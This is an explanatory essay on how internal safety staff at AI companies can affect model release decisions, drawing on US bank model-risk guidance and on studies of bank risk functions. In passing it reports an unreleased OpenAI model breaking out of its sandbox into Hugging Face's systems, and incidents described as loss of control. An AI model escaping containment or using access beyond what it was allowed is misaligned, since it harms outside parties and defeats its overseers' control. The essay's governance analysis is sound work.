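# When Internal Safety Staff Can Change an AI Release Decision

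## How AI companies decide on a release, and who can object

OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) are among the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Each employs safety staff to find and assess a model's risks, not to build or sell it. Safety staff test a model before the public can use it, report what they find and advise on the release decision, but they rarely make that decision themselves. The company can make the model available, delay it, limit it or withhold it.

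Their work therefore affects a release only if it influences the people who decide. Employees raise an internal challenge when they question or object to a decision that is not theirs to make. US bank supervisors call such criticism effective when it comes from objective, informed people and leads to appropriate changes. Whether that happens depends partly on procedure: who sees the evidence, when they see it, and what power they have to act on it. The three companies have set out much of their procedure in safety frameworks, which are published rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release.

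### From training to launch

A release starts with training, in which a model learns first from a very large body of text and then, through reinforcement learning, from repeated attempts at tasks that developers score. Researchers and engineers run this work, while safety and security staff help set the conditions, such as which computer systems the model can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI keeps its frontier models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments with no live internet access. The company restructured these sandboxes after an incident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a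 company that hosts AI models for other developers.

An objection at this point can change or stop a training run. In August 2026 OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until the runs met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI linked these measures to the breach, to test results on a coming model called Astra and to a general tightening of standards. The episode is good evidence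 that a company can halt a run, but much weaker evidence that a dissenting employee can make it do so.

Testing overlaps with training. Some tests measure capability, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or find flaws in secure software. Others examine behaviour, such as whether the model deceives its users or goes beyond its instructions. Employees run many of these tests and outsiders run some. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 external testers from 29 countries access to successive versions of the model over several months, according to its account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its models inside the company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that in July the company had disbanded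 the internal team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says that the team remains.

Safety staff who object during testing can change what the testers look for, how hard they look and how the company classifies the result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model classified as having "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one classified as "Critical" also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its model Astra, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown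 security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Many Astra projects stood idle in the meantime, so any dispute over the rating also affected whether colleagues could go back to work.

The results then go into a safety report. Companies usually publish a version of it, called a "system card", with a new model. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also writes a broader document, the Risk Report. Its subject experts assess the risks and draft the report, and the company then asks other staff to point out weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Their objections can change what the decision-makers read. However, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each model. It must also produce a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable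 than those it has already analysed, but an employee worried about a smaller launch between reports has to raise the concern in another document or meeting.

At OpenAI, the next step is a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders from several departments. The group reviews whether the safeguards reduce severe risk sufficiently. It can recommend deployment, ask for further tests or call for stronger protections, as OpenAI explained when it introduced the current framework. If a safety researcher persuades the group, their concern becomes part of its formal advice. Company leadership makes the final decision and may reject that advice. A decision to go ahead against the stated advice of safety staff is called an override.

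Leadership can also choose caution. OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. When leaders decide on a release, they weigh any objection against the launch plan, promises to customers and news of rivals' upcoming releases, all of which matter less while a model is still in training.

An objector who fails to stop a release may still win limits on it. Product teams can, for example, open the model to a few customers first or switch off some of its functions. After launch, staff monitor how people use the model and how it behaves, and the company can tighten safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model from its own servers. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall copies that others have made. Whether or not the weights are public, the evidence for an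 objection after launch may be harm that somebody has already suffered.

### Who advises, who decides and who can reverse a decision

The formal roles differ more between the companies than their similar vocabulary suggests.

| Company | Person or body | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Advises |
| OpenAI | Company leadership | Decides; may reject the group's advice |
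| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Oversees; can delay a release. The board can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic | Subject experts and other staff | Advise |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide together |
| Anthropic | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Usually learn of the decision afterwards; must approve it in one case |
| Google DeepMind | Safety staff | Advise |
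| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body | Decides whether the safety argument is adequate |

OpenAI's roles come from the second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. It was still working on a framework for the new practices in late September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and its *Safety* news page shows no new version among the posts from 7 October to 9 November. The 2025 text therefore appears to remain in force, with stricter practices added. One of these is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk that is also used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI now thinks some such documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

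At OpenAI, the power to stop a release is held above the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI stated in September 2024 that the Safety and Security Committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns, and the 2025 framework allows the board to reverse leadership's decisions. For safety staff, the practical question is whether a disagreement reaches the committee or the board. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its judgements at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear how many of them the group sees.

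Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has applied since 8 July 2026. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, and the officer's listed duties include approving development and deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive jointly make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. The policy's rules on procedure and governance do not cover a disagreement between the two. The officer can block a release if both must agree, but can only advise if the chief executive's view prevails. This seems the most important gap in the policy for anyone who wants to know how much influence a safety objection has at Anthropic.

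Promptly after the two have approved the Risk Report, the report, the decision and the internal feedback go to Anthropic's board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must both approve the report in advance when Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little danger because other developers' models pose similar dangers anyway. The trust's wider power is indirect. It elects and removes the directors who hold a majority of the board's authorised seats but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which drew on the company's share prospectus. Using that power to change how management is supervised takes months, so it is poorly suited to stopping a launch planned for next week.

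Google DeepMind describes its roles in the least detail. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a "critical capability level", a threshold for severe risk, may go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" has found the safety case adequate. An earlier version gave examples of such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council at Google DeepMind and a Trust and Compliance Council at Google. On paper, this gives the body the power to decide. But Google does not state in the framework who sits on these councils or how many members come from the teams that want to ship the model, so outsiders can hardly judge how independent the decision is.

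### Challenge compared with veto, audit, adversarial testing and whistleblowing

People often use these words interchangeably. Anthropic's policy provides for all of them, which makes the differences easier to see.

Staff who are asked for feedback on a draft Risk Report may argue that a test was too easy or that the conclusion does not follow from the data. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must receive this criticism before they decide, and the board receives it afterwards, but nobody has to agree with it. When marginal risk plays a major role in the argument for going ahead, the board or the trust can veto approval of the report by withholding consent, even if management finds their reasons poor. Staff criticism can improve a decision that nobody wants to block, and without good criticism, the board and the trust may have little idea when to use their veto.

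About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The company states that this review concerns procedure and "not substantive outcomes", so a reckless release could pass if Anthropic had followed those procedures.

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, is an attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around the filters that block help with biological weapons, and compared its results with those of outside researchers whom the company paid for such discoveries between 20 April and 11 September 2026. In October, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met its goal of matching or beating the researchers' combined efforts. Such testing supplies evidence for challenging a release, but someone still has to make the challenge by arguing that a broken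 filter justifies delaying the launch.

Whistleblowers report what they believe to be wrongdoing, through a protected channel or to someone outside the company. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, including to at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This helps an employee who has seen a colleague skip a required test, but it does much less for one who thinks the company followed every rule and still made the wrong decision, because there is no breach to report. Most disagreements about a release are probably of the second kind, since the evidence is uncertain and the rules leave much to judgement.

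### Why banks are the comparison

Banks have employed people to restrain profitable risks for much longer than AI companies have. A lending department earns money, and often bonuses, by making loans. The profit on a bad loan appears at once, but the loss may not appear for years, so lenders have reason to be optimistic. Banks therefore have a separate department, called the risk function, that monitors the risks the business takes and can object to them. Safety staff at AI companies are in a similar position, because they are paid by a company that gains from release and they recommend tests and delays whose costs are certain to prevent harms that may never happen.

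The usual scheme for dividing this work is called "three lines". The first line is the business units that take risks and must manage them day to day. The second is the risk function, which monitors those units and challenges their judgement. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board. The scheme is meant to ensure that people who profit from a risk are not the only ones who judge it, and that someone also checks the work of those who do. Several writers have proposed it for AI companies, where research and product teams would be the first line and safety staff would belong to the second.

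The comparison has limits, most of which make the position of safety staff harder. A bank that lends badly loses its own money first, so its shareholders and executives have a selfish reason to listen to a risk officer, even though depositors and taxpayers may suffer too, as they did in 2008. Much of the harm from an AI model falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI contained its models. The breach later hurt OpenAI as well, through paused training and a lawsuit by the state of California, whose attorney general described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But nobody could have reliably estimated the harm to OpenAI beforehand.

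A bank's risk officers can use decades of default records to estimate how many loans of a given type will fail. Safety staff have no comparable records for a model that attacks well-protected systems unaided, a capability that OpenAI first attributed to one of its models in September 2026. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. A sceptical executive can object that the worst predicted harms have never occurred.

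All three companies largely set their own thresholds and decision roles, whereas government supervisors examine banks and can order them to change. AI developers do face some law, and OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's statute on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. Yet OpenAI (2026) still calls its own Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A company can rewrite its own rules quickly. Anthropic, which describes its policy as voluntary, put five versions into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

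Some of these changes affect what an objector can demand. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI. Under the current policy's narrower promise, Anthropic will delay as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The company reasons that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. The argument is serious, though every developer in a race can make it. Safety staff at Anthropic could once point to a general promise to pause, but in most situations they now have to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer that a pause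 is wise.

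## What makes a challenge effective: the definition from bank supervision

US bank supervisors defined effective challenge because banks were making large decisions with calculations that might be wrong, a narrower problem than AI releases. The definition appears in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers know the guidance as SR 11-7, and it is also numbered OCC 2011-12.

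In the guidance, a "model" is a quantitative method that turns data and assumptions into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Banks use these estimates to approve loans, value investments and decide how much capital to hold. The agencies saw two risks. A model could contain a basic error, or staff could apply a sound model to a product or market it did not suit. AI companies face similar problems. Testers can miss a dangerous capability, or a company can test a model as a chatbot and then release it as an agent that controls a user's computer.

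The agencies asked for "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and "produce appropriate changes". A reviewer fails this standard if nobody acts on their memo, however excellent it is, or if they persuade the bank to make a good model worse.

### Incentives, competence and influence

According to the Federal Reserve and OCC, effective challenge depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence.

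Reviewers have stronger incentives to object when their work is separate from the model's development and when pay and company culture support them. Validators, the staff who check a model, should generally not build or use it or have a stake in whether it passes. Banks can also tie validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their reviews. But the agencies said that independence "is not an end in itself" and that supervisors should judge it "by actions and outcomes". They let developers do some of the checking, as long as an independent person critically reviewed that work and ran additional checks.

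Competence requires technical knowledge, modelling skill and familiarity with the business that will use the model. The agencies called the developer an important source of information but warned validators not to rely on the developer as an objective or sole source. This advice is hard to follow when few people outside the development team understand the model.

Influence comes from explicit authority, stature in the organisation and support from higher management. Validators need the authority to challenge developers and to take their findings to higher management, and their own boss needs enough standing to ensure that others fix problems in time. Risk-control staff should also be able to restrict a model's use. If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until it has resolved them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory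 Group, which only advises, has no comparable formal power.

### Why seniority and access are separate problems

Authority, rank and executive support help make other people listen to reviewers, but reviewers also need findings to report and time to produce them. The agencies covered these needs in other parts of the guidance, mostly as duties of the people around the validators: the business unit that owns a model should provide all the information validators need, and the bank should give them adequate resources.

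An AI company can meet some of these needs and not others, so it helps to divide influence into seniority and access. Seniority is the rank and authority that oblige others to listen. Access means seeing the facts in time, having the time and resources to test, and being able to reach the decision-makers and the board. A head of safety who reports to the chief executive but receives the final model two days before launch can demand a meeting, but she has little to present at it, and a higher title would not change that. A junior tester who has worked on the same model for four months may have found a serious flaw. More testing time would not help if the tester knows nobody who could delay the release.

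The two partly overlap, because a senior person can usually demand information and a well-informed one can gain standing. Timing also matters more for some AI releases than for most bank models, because an AI company cannot take back published weights, while a bank can correct a loan model after a few bad months, at some cost.

### What supervisors changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 text. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), or SR 26-2, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of its effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk.

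Effective challenge remains, and the people who provide it still need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The first and third of these correspond to the old conditions of competence and influence. Independence replaces the old condition of incentives but is narrower, because a reviewer can sit in a separate department and still expect a bonus if the product launches on time.

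The agencies also cut much of the detail about how to secure these conditions. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, points out that they removed the suggestion to link pay to the quality of reviews, the minimum of one review a year and the board's annual approval of policy. They no longer recommend that risk-control staff have authority to restrict a model. They also removed a passage on why a model's users make weak critics of it.

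The agencies now state that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". The 2011 guidance had made much the same point by judging independence on results. This is reasonable, because a separate department can approve everything it receives, while a sceptical colleague on the same team may find the one assumption that matters. But an outsider can read an organisation chart far more easily than judge the rigour of a private review, so structure is often the only evidence of good challenge the public has, even though it is weak evidence. A company that merged its reviewers into its product teams could claim that nothing important had changed, and the public would struggle to check.

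The Federal Reserve and its partners still expect banks to validate a model before first using it, but they now accept that an "urgent business need" may require a bank to start earlier, with limits on use or closer monitoring. The 2011 text also allowed exceptions, including temporary ones granted by risk-control staff and cases in which a lack of data made full validation impossible. Business urgency is a looser reason, and an AI company that expects a rival to launch next week could cite it for almost any release.

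The new guidance is explicitly non-binding. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe or unsound practices. Sullivan & Cromwell note that the 2011 guidance was also formally non-binding, but that its repeated references to supervisory expectations left banks unsure what would happen if they ignored it.

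The agencies also excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Supervisors continued to ask about both. In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, from unnamed sources, that examiners were using existing frameworks, including model risk management, to assess how banks used AI. On 4 November the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it covers both kinds of AI but creates no new requirements.

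Neither the 2011 nor the 2026 guidance governs an AI developer's decision to release a model, and no supervisor will enforce the definition at AI companies. The definition is still useful to them because it lists the conditions to check.

### The dispute over repeal

The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, called for the repeal of SR 11-7 in April 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025) reported that October on the group's broader argument that outdated supervision was slowing the adoption of tools against fraud and other risks. Critics of the guidance also complained that examiners had extended it to minor tools, and even to things that were not models, and that banks had built large bureaucracies as a result to check calculations with no financial consequence.

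Many of the people who ran those checks disagreed. Central Banking's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’* found senior model-risk executives, some at the lobby's own member banks, who wanted to keep the guidance so that supervision and audit would stay consistent. Congress considered a middle course in a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Model Risk Management Modernization Act* (2026), which would have required the guidance to be clarified and modernised. The agencies acted before any such law passed, and a model-risk executive quoted in *Hopes, fears and ‘mass confusion’* complained that "nobody knows what to do".

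Both camps had something to gain. Bank executives pay for validation and wait for its results, while model-risk managers owe part of their budgets and status to the rules. The critics have a strong point about scope, because validating a trivial spreadsheet takes time away from validating the model that prices mortgages. The managers worry about having too little power. In *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, a commentary on the trade site Risk.net, some of them described warnings that senior management noted but rarely treated as urgent unless regulators stepped in. Some banks pressed the model-risk team until an inconvenient result looked better.

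These complaints are plausible, but they are anonymous and come from people with a stake in the matter. The same commentary also names Barclays and JP Morgan as banks where staff felt that leaders took the work more seriously. If the complaints are right, many validators get part of their influence from the supervisor, and a bank may listen to them less once the supervisor promises not to criticise. Safety staff at AI companies have much less of this kind of influence.

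### Why the conditions multiply

Suppose an AI model has a flaw that ought to change the release decision. Somebody must find the flaw, tell the people who decide, and get them to act. The chance that all of this happens is:

*chance of finding the flaw × chance of voicing it once found × chance of action once voiced*

For the most part, competence affects whether staff find the flaw, incentives affect whether they voice it, and seniority affects whether leaders act. Access matters at two points, because staff need time and information to find the flaw and a route to the people in charge to get a decision. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

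| Case | Found | Voiced | Acted on | Flaw changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Perfect detection | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Leaders twice as likely to act | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

At the starting point, the company has excellent testers and candid staff, but five in six flaws still make no difference to the release. Perfect testing would barely help, because the chance that a flaw changes the release can't exceed the smallest of the three chances. As long as leaders act on only a fifth of the objections they hear, better testing and more candour can't raise it above 0.2.

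If the company instead found 0.2 of its flaws and acted on 0.9 of the objections, the result would again be 0.16, but the obvious thing to improve would be testing. The formula implies that a company should work on its weakest step, but it doesn't show which step that is. The complaints on Risk.net suggest that at some banks the weakest step is acting on objections.

Multiplying the three chances is correct as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The table also assumes that the company can change one chance without affecting the others, which is probably not true.

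Staff who watch leaders ignore objections may stop making them. Suppose staff detect 90% of problems but voice only half of those, because leaders act on only a fifth of the objections they hear. Leaders then act on 9% of all problems. If leaders become twice as willing to act, and staff respond by voicing 80% of what they find, that share rises to 29%, more than three times as high. It would only have doubled if staff had kept voicing half.

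Better detection may also help more than the table suggests, because a tester who demonstrates a working attack is more persuasive than one who reports a worrying score. If perfect detection brought stronger evidence that raised the chance of action from 0.2 to 0.3, the result would be 0.27, not 0.18. But staff who voice every slight doubt may teach leaders to take them less seriously.

Averages can hide a more serious problem. In a hypothetical company, half of all flaws are easy to fix and half would delay the launch, and testers find 0.9 of each kind. Staff raise every easy flaw they find, and leaders act on 0.35 of those raised. Staff raise 0.8 of the launch-delaying flaws they find, and leaders act on 0.05 of those raised. The simple averages for the three steps are still 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Leaders act on about 0.18 of all flaws, but on less than 0.04 of those that would delay the launch.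 The company could truthfully report that it often acts on safety advice, even though it almost never accepts advice that would delay a launch.

Adding a second review team helps less than it seems to if both teams report to the same executive. With two equally good teams working separately, the chance that at least one finds and voices the flaw rises from 0.81 to 0.96. But if the executive has a 0.2 chance of acting no matter how many people raise the flaw, the chance that it is raised and acted on is only 0.19. If the teams instead reported to different people who could each stop the release and who judged independently, that chance would be about 0.30.

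The exact numbers are not very reliable. But if leaders will not act on any evidence, the result is zero, no matter how good the testers are.

### How to tell whether challenge works

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC proposed judging influence by "a pattern of actual instances" in which validation had led a bank to appropriately change a model or how it used one. The agencies left this test out of the 2026 version of the guidance. It is still a better test than a job title, but it is difficult to apply to AI releases.

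Overrides reach the press more often than quiet fixes. A safety researcher who loses an argument may resign and explain why in public, but if she wins, an engineer repairs a filter and the launch goes ahead without news coverage. Press reports therefore probably make safety staff look less influential than they are. Company accounts are likely to make them look more influential than they are, since the company chooses which fixes to describe. Even a public delay can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's stated reason for holding back GPT‑6.1 Astra didn't make clear whether an internal objection had changed anyone's mind.

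Counting changes also undervalues a respected reviewer. If product managers know that she will reject an agent with unrestricted access to a user's bank account, they will probably add restrictions before she sees the plan. She then approves it without comment, and her record looks the same as that of a reviewer who never objects or one whom everybody ignores.

Some objections are also wrong. Suppose a company plans 100 releases, ten of which have a serious flaw. Its safety staff object to nine of those ten and to 18 of the 90 sound ones, for a total of 27 objections. If leaders accept nine objections, the acceptance rate is one third whether all nine were right or all nine were wrong. If they accepted all 27, they would catch nine of the ten flawed releases but delay 18 sound ones, and product teams would soon have good reason to resent the reviewers.

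Banks can check some of these judgements later by comparing a model's forecasts with what happened. AI companies can do the same for specific predictions, for example that users will break a new filter within a month. Checking is much harder when the objection concerns a rare disaster. If the company releases its AI model and nothing happens, the objector may have been wrong or the company may have been lucky, and if the company delays, nobody sees what the release would have done.

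Good records would reduce these problems. The 2011 guidance asked banks to document recommendations, responses and exceptions, and asked internal auditors to check whether validation happened on time. For AI releases, the most useful records would be these:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Each objection, with its date, evidence and requested change | Did staff speak up, and how early? |
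| The release plan before and after review | Did the objection change anything? |
| Written reasons for every override, signed by the person who decided | Did leaders answer the objection? |
| Dates when testers received the model and when the company set the launch date | Was there time to test? |
| Conditions for release, with deadlines and proof of completion | Did the promised fixes happen? |
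| Flaws that users or outside researchers found later | What did the testers miss? |

The release plans matter most, because they help the company distinguish changes that follow an objection from changes it was going to make anyway. With early drafts, the company could also give a respected reviewer some credit for the restrictions that product managers add before she sees a plan. None of these records would show the objections that staff decided not to raise. To find those, the company would need anonymous surveys, or an auditor who compares the testers' working notes with the report that reached the executives.

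The 2011 guidance uses "override" in a different sense, to mean a user's decision to set aside a model's estimate. The agencies advised banks to record why users did this and to track how those decisions turned out. An AI company could do the same each time its leaders reject safety advice. After 20 or 30 such decisions, its board would have some idea whether the leaders or the safety staff had shown better judgement, at least for harms that show up quickly.

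Anthropic already sends its board the internal feedback on a Risk Report along with the decision, so its directors could start making this comparison now. Outsiders cannot make it because they have no comparable records from any AI company. More evidence is available on banks, and researchers have used it to compare the results of banks with stronger and weaker risk functions.

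## What bank data show about strong risk functions

Banks listed on US stock exchanges must disclose the pay of their five best-paid executives, and their filings also describe senior managers and board committees. Researchers can use these filings to estimate how much standing a bank gave its risk function before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, then look at how the bank fared.

### Measuring a risk officer's standing

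In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli built a Risk Management Index for 72 bank holding companies, the parent companies of US banks, from 1994 to 2009. These were the listed companies among the 100 largest, and they held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The index combines four facts about a bank's chief risk officer with two about the board committee that oversees risk.

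| Component | How the researchers measured it | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer present | Someone is in charge of risk across the whole bank | 81% of cases |
| Executive rank | The risk officer is an executive officer | 40% of cases |
| Top-five pay | The risk officer is among the five best-paid executives | 21% of cases |
| Relative pay | Risk officer's pay, without shares and options, divided by the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
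| Committee experience | At least one independent director on the committee has worked in banking or finance | 31% of cases |
| Committee activity | The committee met more often than the average for that year | 44% of cases |

Each case is one bank in one year. Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six facts into a single score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives the most weight to features that tend to occur together. They therefore did not have to decide how much a risk officer's pay should count relative to a committee's experience. But a feature can get a large weight because strong banks usually have it, even if it does nothing to prevent losses. Scores averaged about 0.6. Shortly before the crisis, Wells Fargo scored 1.27 and Citigroup 0.48.

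About four fifths of the pay ratios are not based on a risk officer's actual pay. Banks disclose pay only for their five highest earners, so when the risk officer was not among them, the researchers set the ratio one percentage point below that of the fifth-highest earner. If a bank had no risk officer, they used the finance chief's pay or the same estimate. The researchers argue that these substitutes make a real effect harder to detect, because weak risk officers appear better paid than they were.

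They also counted chief credit, lending and compliance officers as chief risk officers if their duties covered the whole bank. By this definition, 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994 and 96% had one in 2006. Since nearly every bank had filled the post just before the crisis, most of the difference between banks' scores at that time came from the officer's rank and pay and from the board committee.

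### How high-scoring banks fared in the crisis

Tail risk is the danger of rare but very large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli measured it by averaging the losses on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a given year, or about 12 or 13 days. Over the whole period, the average loss on those days was 4.7% a day.

They then compared each bank's average score for 2005 and 2006 with its results in 2007 and 2008, controlling for size, capital, earlier bad loans and other features. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large difference, had 10.6% less tail risk, a 41.6% better annual stock return and an 89% better return on assets. These percentages are relative to the averages for the two crisis years. In absolute terms, multiplying the published estimates by the index's standard deviation over the full period (0.28) gives differences of roughly 0.8 percentage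 points on a very bad day, nine points in annual stock return and half a point in return on assets. By the same calculation, bad loans (those at least 90 days overdue or no longer earning interest) were lower by about half a percentage point of total assets. Bad loans averaged only 0.8% of assets over the whole period, although they rose in the crisis.

The evidence on how strong risk functions achieved this is thinner. A 2010 draft of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* reported that high-scoring banks held fewer of the private mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the crisis and traded fewer derivatives. The later version found no significant difference in derivatives trading, and the result for mortgage securities was no longer statistically significant after allowing for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks. High-scoring banks made better loans or managed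 them better, but it is unclear whether their risk officers kept them out of those mortgage securities.

Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a one-standard-deviation higher score in one year was associated with 5.4% less tail risk the next year. Without controls, the correlation is close to zero, because large banks tend to have both higher scores and higher tail risk. High-scoring banks also had a higher return on assets, both in ordinary years and in the crisis. But their shares did better only in 2007 and 2008, so in a normal year executives had little incentive from shareholders to pay for a strong risk function.

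### Did the risk officers cause the difference?

A cautious board may appoint a powerful risk officer and also turn down doubtful mortgages. If the bank then does well in a crisis, the risk officer appears to have protected it, even if it would have lent just as carefully without her. Past risk can also explain both a risk officer's power and a bank's later caution, since a bank may promote its risk officer and cut its risks after a frightening loss. By contrast, banks that plan to take large risks may hire strong risk officers because they need them, which would hide a real benefit of having those officers.

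Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of these patterns after the Russian financial crisis of 1998, which hit some US banks hard. Banks with high tail risk in 1998 had lower scores in the following decade than otherwise similar banks, and their scores rose no faster. If banks had learned from their losses, the worst-hit ones should have strengthened their risk functions most. The findings suggest instead that some banks have a lasting appetite for risk that also keeps their risk functions weak. A hidden cause like this could produce a misleading correlation.

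The researchers therefore compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the influence of any trait that stays constant, such as a long-standing culture. The estimated effect grew, and a one-standard-deviation rise in a bank's score was now associated with 13.2% less tail risk. But this method cannot account for a change in a bank's attitude to risk. If a new chief executive arrives in 2003, promotes the risk officer and sells the riskiest assets, the estimated effect of the promotion will still include the reduction in risk from the sale.

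To address that problem, they used an instrumental variable, something that shifts a bank's score without otherwise affecting its risk. They chose the average rise in scores between 1998 and 2000 among other banks of similar size. A bank might follow its peers in strengthening its risk function, but its peers' decisions in 1999 should not directly affect its own losses in 2008. Higher scores were again associated with lower risk, although for tail risk the result was significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. Nobody can fully check the assumption that peers' decisions have no direct effect, since banks of similar size may also share customers, markets and examiners. Another test, which accounted for each bank's tail risk in the two previous years, also found lower risk at banks with higher scores.

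The researchers concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole relationship. They believed, reasonably it seems, that both these changes and real restraint by risk officers mattered in practice.

The researchers also tried to separate the effects of the risk officer and the board committee. Higher return on assets in the crisis was associated mainly with the risk officer's relative pay, while lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better stock returns were associated mainly with a more experienced and active committee. Over the longer period, only relative pay had a significant link with tail risk, and neither measure did when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time. The index as a whole predicts risk better than either part, so the study doesn't show whether a company should promote its risk officer or improve its board committee.

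### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

The index does not cover whom the risk officer reports to. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2010), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis*, collected this information for 85 US banks as of 2006. They expected an officer who reported to the chief executive to have less power, because chief executives gain pay and prestige from growth.

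Between July 2007 and December 2008, these banks' shares lost 26% on average. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did 24 to 39 percentage points better than the comparison group, depending on which other features the researchers controlled for. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did 28 to 37 points worse. Return on assets and return on equity showed the same pattern.

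These differences are huge, but they come from very few banks. Only seven of the 85 had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive, so two or three unusually lucky or unlucky banks could change the result a good deal. The comparison group is also mixed. The risk officer sat on the executive board in 31 of the banks, so many of these officers must have reported to someone else, such as the finance chief, or worked at banks that did not make the reporting line clear.

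The researchers used reporting lines from before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have caused them. They also controlled for bank size, capital, earlier returns and the mix of loans and deposits. But they used ordinary regressions, which do not separate the effect of the reporting line from the effect of a bank's general caution. A board that insists on hearing directly from the risk officer probably pays more attention to risk in other ways too.

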